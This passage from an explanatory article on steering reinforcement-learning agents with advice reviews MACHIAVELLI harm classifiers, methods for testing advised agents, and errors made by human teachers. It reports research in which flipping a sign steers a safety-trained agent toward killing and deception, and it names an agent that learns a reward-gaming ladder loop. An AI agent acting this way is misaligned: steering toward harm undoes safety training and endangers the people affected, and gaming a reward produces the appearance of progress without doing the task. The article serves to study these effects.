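The penalty-trained agent kept 93 per cent of the plain agent's points, while the equal mixture kept 53 per cent. The equal mixture scored 12 fewer points than the penalty-trained agent and had about 6 fewer violations. At w = 0.2, the mixture had the same violation score as the penalty-trained agent but 8 fewer points. Adding this mixture to the penalty-trained agent lowered its points from 27.65 to 18.3 and its violations only from 106 to 104.

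### Why averaging costs so many points

One likely reason is that points depend on sequences of choices. At w = 0.2, the classifiers intervene at least once in 89 per cent of the trained agent's ten-choice sequences. Each intervention can also send the agent into a part of the story that it rarely saw in training, where its value estimates are less reliable.

The formula also lets the classifiers change the policy when none of the available actions is harmful. Suppose a killing classifier gives three actions raw scores of −5, −3 and −4. All three look safe, with harm probabilities of about 0.7, 4.7 and 1.8 per cent, but the softmax turns the scores into advice of (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). If the trained agent's policy is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), an equal mixture changes it to (0.38, 0.44, 0.17), so the agent takes its preferred action less than half the time for no good reason. Multiplying each learned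 probability by the probability that the action is harmless would leave the policy almost unchanged, at (0.10, 0.79, 0.10).

The paper's results for steering toward harm suggest that much of the fall in violations comes from this disruption. When Mujtaba and colleagues used the classifiers to steer the plain agent toward harm at w = 0.2, its total violations still fell from 162 to 108, close to the 106 it had when steered away from harm. Even at w = 0.8, steering toward harm gave only 110. Any interference with a skilled player seems to prevent many of the violations that come with earning points. Mixing random choices into the agent's play would show how many, but the paper does not include that test.

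The direction of the advice matters much more for the specific harm it targets. At w = 0.8, agents steered away from deception scored 71 on deception, agents steered towards it scored 159, and the plain agent scored 142.

### What the mixture offers in return

The table below compares the methods on five individual harms. Each figure for a mixture or classifier comes from an agent steered away from only that harm.

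| Harm | Points only | Trained with penalty | Mixture, w = 0.5 | Classifiers alone | True labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 | 29 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 84 | 76 | 30 |
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

In the main results, the equal mixture scored lower than the penalty on all ten harms, though the difference for killing was negligible. For physical harm, the paper gives the equal mixture two different scores, 85 and 104. No single agent achieved all these low scores, so they don't show that one agent can reduce all ten harms at once.

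The plain agent's scores also varied widely between games. Its killing score had a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190. With only ten games, the mixture's improvements on stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

The strongest argument for the mixture is that it avoids retraining the agent. Training took several hours for each agent and game, whereas one set of classifiers served all ten games without further training. The owner can also change w, or switch to a different harm, while the agent is in use. The method is therefore useful when retraining is impossible or the rules change often. If the owner can retrain and the rules are stable, these results favour the penalty.

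### Multiplying instead

Nobody has published a test of the product rule with these classifiers on MACHIAVELLI. The closest evidence comes from a method for making trained agents fairer. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a trained agent's action probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with each action's estimated fairness. This solves the same kind of optimisation problem as the product rule described earlier, but the trained policy takes the place of the advice. The agent seeks fairness and is penalised for departing from what it has learned.

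The fairness measure gives the most weight to the group that has received least. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, returns of 2 and 10 for two groups score 2 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 14, while returns of 6 and 6 score 18. Whether an action is fair therefore depends on what each group has received so far. The method trains a separate value estimate that takes these running totals into account, using recordings of the original agent with a little added exploration. This estimate covers long-term effects, unlike a classifier that scores one choice at a time.

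Siddique and colleagues report that fairness improved substantially while performance on the original task held up. This makes it worth testing whether multiplying would have prevented the loss of points in MACHIAVELLI, but doesn't prove it would have, because the tasks and goals differ.

### Errors in the classifiers and the labels

The classifiers' average accuracy of 88.8 per cent is a poor guide to their performance because most harms are rare. Killing appears in about one example in 100, so a classifier that never flagged it would be about 99 per cent accurate. The actual killing classifier was 92.5 per cent accurate and caught 94 per cent of killings, but the paper's scores imply that only about 11 per cent of its flags were correct. The figure was 29 per cent for deception and about 1 per cent for unfairness.

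Mujtaba and colleagues chose to catch as many harms as possible and accept false alarms, which they consider less risky than missed harms. But false alarms steer the agent away from harmless actions that earn points. The classifiers also missed a third of the unfair actions. An agent that followed the unfairness classifier alone scored 90, compared with 23 for an agent that used the true labels.

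Better classifiers would not solve everything. Agents that followed the true labels earned only 13.1 points, because avoiding harm does not teach an agent how to win. People also disagree about the labels. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, showed crowdworkers 210 scenes from the games that Hendrycks and colleagues had labelled. The workers agreed with the original label of good or bad 67 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues had labelled each action without considering its context, so breaking into a house always counted as bad.

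### Conflicts between harms

Avoiding one harm can push an agent towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying often moved the other way. They suggest that in many scenes the alternative to a serious wrong is a milder one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him.

The formula handles such choices badly because it weights all classifiers equally. Suppose an agent must either lie or kill. The deception classifier assigns nearly all its probability to killing, while the killing classifier assigns nearly all of it to lying. Averaging them gives each action a probability of about 0.5, so the advice favors neither. A designer who considers killing worse needs unequal weights, which the researchers leave to future work.

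Adding a second target also halves the weight of the first. In the equal mixture, the deception score was 79 when deception was the only target, 88 when the agent also had to avoid non-physical harm, and 90 when it also had to avoid physical harm. Agents using the true labels scored 34 with one target and 38 and 33 with two, so a second target did not in itself make agents much more deceptive.

### Steering towards harm

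Changing the sign s_i from −1 to +1 makes the agent seek the harm it was avoiding. Mujtaba and colleagues did this to the penalty-trained agent with w = 0.8. Its killing score rose from 102 to 163 and its deception score from 98 to 162, both close to or above the plain agent's scores. It also became much less capable, with its points falling to 14.6. They present this as a way to correct an agent that learned the wrong values, but it also lets anyone who controls how the agent's actions are chosen undo the effects of safety training.

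Value addition can be reversed in the same way. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to rate actions as −1, 0 or +1 for a personality trait, then added a multiple of the rating to the agent's values. A positive multiple strengthened the trait and a negative one weakened it. The traits included agreeableness, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Over 15 text adventures, agents steered towards psychopathy averaged 6.0 points, those steered away from it 5.3, and those without the classifier 5.6. These differences are small, but in games that reward harm, an owner who checks only the score could miss such a change.

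## Testing whether advice helped or biased the agent

A learning curve that rises quickly doesn't prove that the advice helped. The warehouse robot might have learned just as fast without the rule, or the rule might have earned the reward without any learning. The robot might also end up performing worse than it would have alone. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs to compare the robot with other agents, use several measures, and test it with deliberately corrupted advice.

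### Agents to compare

The designer should compare the advised agent with:

- an unadvised agent that uses the same learning algorithm, to show what the advice added
- the advisor acting alone, to show how much of the score needed no learning
- an agent that first imitates the advisor and then learns from reward, to show whether it was worth merging the two throughout training.

Published tests often leave out the advisor acting alone, as Bianchi and colleagues did on Mountain Car.

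Shuffling the advice is a useful extra control. The designer assigns the rule's outputs to junctions at random, so the robot receives "go straight" as often as before but no longer specifically in clear aisles. If it learns as fast as with the original advice, the gain comes from a general preference for going straight, and the condition "in a clear aisle" adds nothing.

The agent trained without advice needs good settings, because any advice looks useful when compared with a badly tuned agent. Dagenais and David chose the learning rate and other settings in their frozen-lake test to suit the unadvised agent.

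### Measures and a worked example

Suppose an unadvised robot's score climbs steadily from 0 to 75 points over 10 million steps and then to 100 over the next 10 million. An advised robot reaches 75 points after 4 million steps and 85 after 8 million, then stops improving. The *speed-up* is the number of steps the unadvised robot needs to reach a threshold, divided by the number the advised robot needs.

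| Threshold | Unadvised, million steps | Advised, million steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 85 | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 90 | 16 | Never | None |

A designer who reported only the 75-point threshold would claim a speed-up of 2.5 and miss a loss of 15 points at the end. The designer should therefore choose the thresholds before the test and put at least one close to the best known score. Runs that never reach a threshold must stay in the results, because an average over only the successful runs hides the failures. The test must also be long enough to reveal the loss, since the advised robot still leads by 85 points to 80 at 12 million steps.

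The advised robot earns more total reward during learning, even though its final reward is lower. Over 20 million steps, it averages 74.5 points and the unadvised robot averages 62.5. The unadvised robot's total would not catch up until about 36 million steps. If the robot does useful work while it learns and the building closes after 20 million steps, the advised robot is the better choice despite its bias.

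The designer can measure reward without the advisor by pausing learning at regular intervals, setting the advice weight to zero and letting the robot make some deliveries alone. These deliveries should stay out of the training data, since experience of acting alone would change what the robot learns. If the robot scores 85 with the advisor and 98 without, the advice is overriding a good learned policy, and the designer can withdraw it. If it scores only 40 without the advisor, it depends on the advice. If it scores 85 both with and without the advisor, the learned policy falls short, probably because the advice kept the robot from trying something better.

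Small tests can easily miss a bias. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the designer needs about 36 runs of each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. With five runs of each, the difference would have to be about 30 points to give the same chance of detection.

### Corrupting the advice on purpose

The designer rarely knows exactly how wrong a rule is, but can corrupt good advice by a known amount and see how the agent performs. The corruption must affect only the advice and leave the reward and the final evaluation unchanged. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, does this by withholding half of the users' feedback or replacing it with confident falsehoods.

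Each kind of damage needs its own test:

- For random errors, the program replaces the advised action with a wrong one with a set probability, and draws again at every step.
- For systematic errors, the program picks a set of states before training and gives the same wrong action there every time.
- For missing coverage, the function returns neutral advice throughout a region, such as the whole loading bay.

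Random errors are the easiest for an agent to overcome. Suppose a robot must choose correctly at ten junctions to make a delivery, and it always follows an advisor that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are random, the robot still completes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its deliveries, so it soon finds the reward and can learn from it. If the advisor is always wrong at two junctions and always right at the other eight, its accuracy is the same but the robot never completes a delivery.

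An advisor's accuracy should be weighted by how often the robot visits each state. An advisor that is wrong in 5 per cent of states may be wrong on half of all steps if the robot passes through those states very often.

Simulated teachers usually make random errors. In research on agents that learn from comparing stretches of behaviour, *STAIR* (2025) uses a teacher that gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) flips 10 or 15 per cent of the answers, and notes that this affects easy and hard comparisons alike. Simulated teachers can also leave questions unanswered. In B-Pref, an older benchmark, the teacher skips a question when both stretches are poor. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) shows only one stretch per question, so it drops answers at random instead.

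Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, suggest giving simulated teachers more varied faults. A program can delay its advice, cover only part of the task, favour praise over criticism or change its goal midway. A partly trained agent can stand in for a teacher with fixed misconceptions. Their demonstration varied only accuracy and availability (how often the teacher responds), using 36 simulated teachers on Mountain Car with 100 runs each. A small amount of accurate feedback helped greatly, and further feedback added less and less. Performance dropped most sharply when accuracy fell to 40 per cent. The agent received this feedback as reward, so the figures don't apply directly to policy shaping.

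### What mistakes people make

In Bignold, Cruz and colleagues' *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), twenty students with no background in machine learning each taught a Mountain Car agent for one attempt. Ten recommended actions, and ten judged whether the agent's last action was good or bad. The recommendations were correct 94.9 per cent of the time and the judgements only 48.5 per cent. The researchers had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand, so people who have to work out the task themselves may do worse.

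Wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, probably because people responded slightly late. Elsewhere, a late recommendation is usually still correct because neighbouring states tend to need the same action. A late judgement is more likely to be wrong because an untrained agent has often switched to a different action by then. If lateness is the cause, a designer can recover much of the information by applying each judgement to an earlier step, whereas giving the judgements less weight would only discard it. The judges also favoured praise, which made up 66 per cent of their feedback.

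*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people take over from a robot while it learns. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 runs contained about 40,000 steps under human control. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and a single bad action did little to predict when they would. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. After a typical correction, the robot was about three times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action.

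The researchers judged the corrections using value estimates from an agent that had already learned the task. Such an agent may know only one good way to pick up an object and undervalue a different grasp that works equally well. They found that people's solutions often differed from the one the robot eventually learned, so some of the apparent error in the corrections may be a difference in strategy.

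### People against a perfect program

The same problem can make a supposedly perfect simulated teacher worse than a person. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested Griffith and colleagues' algorithm with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A program with a winning policy labelled the same videos. The researchers set the consistency C to 0.7, trained Q-learning agents on each set of labels, and compared the agents' average scores over 1,000 training games, because every agent eventually learned to play well.

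| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with a winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The program marked every departure from its own policy as bad, including moves that would also have won, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat 30 training runs per teacher as independent samples. Even if each teacher counts only once, the people who received no instruction about silence still outperform the program on both boards.

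These volunteers gave no label for about 30 per cent of the actions. Agents learned faster when they counted silence as approval, even if the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would count as disapproval. But the videos showed fairly good play, and labelling every action in them good worked better than labelling every action bad. A designer shouldn't assume that silence means approval when the agent is still moving at random.

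### Stored advice turns random errors into systematic ones

An agent that follows a written rule or stored advice will repeat any mistakes in it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) gave a Mountain Car agent a simulated teacher as accurate as the students who had recommended actions. An agent that stored every recommendation and always obeyed it learned quickly at first, but as wrong recommendations accumulated, it lost the ability to build up speed and got stuck. Another agent followed its stored advice 80 per cent of the time at first and less after each attempt, and it stayed ahead of both the obedient agent and one that received no advice. When the teacher was right only 47 per cent of the time, storing the advice did more harm than discarding it after one use.

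Bignold and colleagues also compared separate recommendations for each state with general rules. Both led to similar performance on Mountain Car, but the teacher had to give 254 recommendations in the first case and only two rules in the second. In a driving game, the figures were 232 and two. The study did not measure how long a person would take to write the rules.

Gaps in the advice hurt the agent more than the amount of advice would suggest. When the teacher advised only at the bottom of the valley, the agent did worse than one without advice. The researchers suspect the advice weight fell too slowly, but the underlying rule was optimal for the task, so the cause remains unclear.

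### When a simulated teacher gives the wrong verdict

Testing an agent with randomly timed advice can also make a useful setting look like a mistake. Krening and Feigh tested an agent that repeats each instruction for several steps, using a program that offered advice on a random 20 per cent of steps. Repeating instructions for five steps gave worse final performance than following them for one, because the agent kept driving into walls and the program rarely corrected it, whereas a person would have done so at once. With two well-timed instructions, the same five-step agent finished the task by the shortest route on every attempt.

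Krening and Feigh also had 24 people train this agent and a policy-shaping agent that learned from praise and criticism. The participants found the agent that took instructions less frustrating and more intelligent. Frustration matters because a frustrated person may stop giving advice, and tests with a simulated teacher can't measure it.

The choice of simulated teacher can change which learning method appears best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in all, and repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated supervisor. A method that imitates corrections did well when the supervisor reacted to single bad actions. A method that adds corrections to the robot's stored experience did better when interventions came at random. Only a supervisor that stepped in after progress had stalled ranked all six methods in the same order as people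 did. Even so, only 17.5 per cent of its predictions of individual interventions were correct, and the matching ranking rests on a small sample.

Programs that use a language model to play the person have a similar weakness. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept an AI assistant fixed and changed only the model that played its user. The share of tasks finished on time ranged from 2.2 to 28.9 per cent. A designer can use simulated teachers to find faults cheaply, but should check the final choice of method with a few real people, ideally people who did not build the system.

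### Symptoms, causes and checks

Some faults are easier to recognise from the agent's behaviour than from its score. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent was advised to go up whenever it was on a ladder, through higher Q-values for that move. It learned to climb down so it could climb up again, the same kind of loop that a plain bonus reward can cause.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found a related fault when they gave their robot a bonus for steps under human control. With a single value estimate, the bonus also raised the estimated value of the states before each correction, where the robot had been failing, and larger bonuses made performance worse. They fixed this by estimating the value of later steps separately, without the bonus. Performance then stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

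| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes round in a loop | A bonus for advised actions has entered the reward or the stored values | Apply the bonus only when the agent chooses an action, and see whether the loop stops |
| Reward levels off early, near the advisor's own score | The advice weight is too high or never falls | Set the weight to zero for some test runs |
| Performance collapses when the advisor is removed | The agent has had too little practice in making its own choices | Test without the advisor throughout training, and withdraw it more gradually |
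| The score is the same without the advisor but below the unadvised agent's | The agent has copied the advisor's mistakes or never tried the alternatives | Count how often it has tried other actions where the advice is wrong |
| Learning starts fast, then performance declines | The agent keeps repeating wrong stored advice | Discard the stored advice and continue training |
| The agent never succeeds, however long it trains | A directive rules out a necessary action | Look for zeros in the advice and replace them with small probabilities |
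| Advice has no effect at all | The rule rarely applies, its weight is tiny, or the agent already knows what it says | Count the steps on which the advice changes the most likely action |
| Shuffled advice works just as well | The gain comes from a general preference for some actions or from different exploration | Give the unadvised agent the same general preference and retune its exploration |
| Advice works in simulation but not with people | People's errors are late or systematic | Map the errors by state, and try applying the advice to earlier steps |
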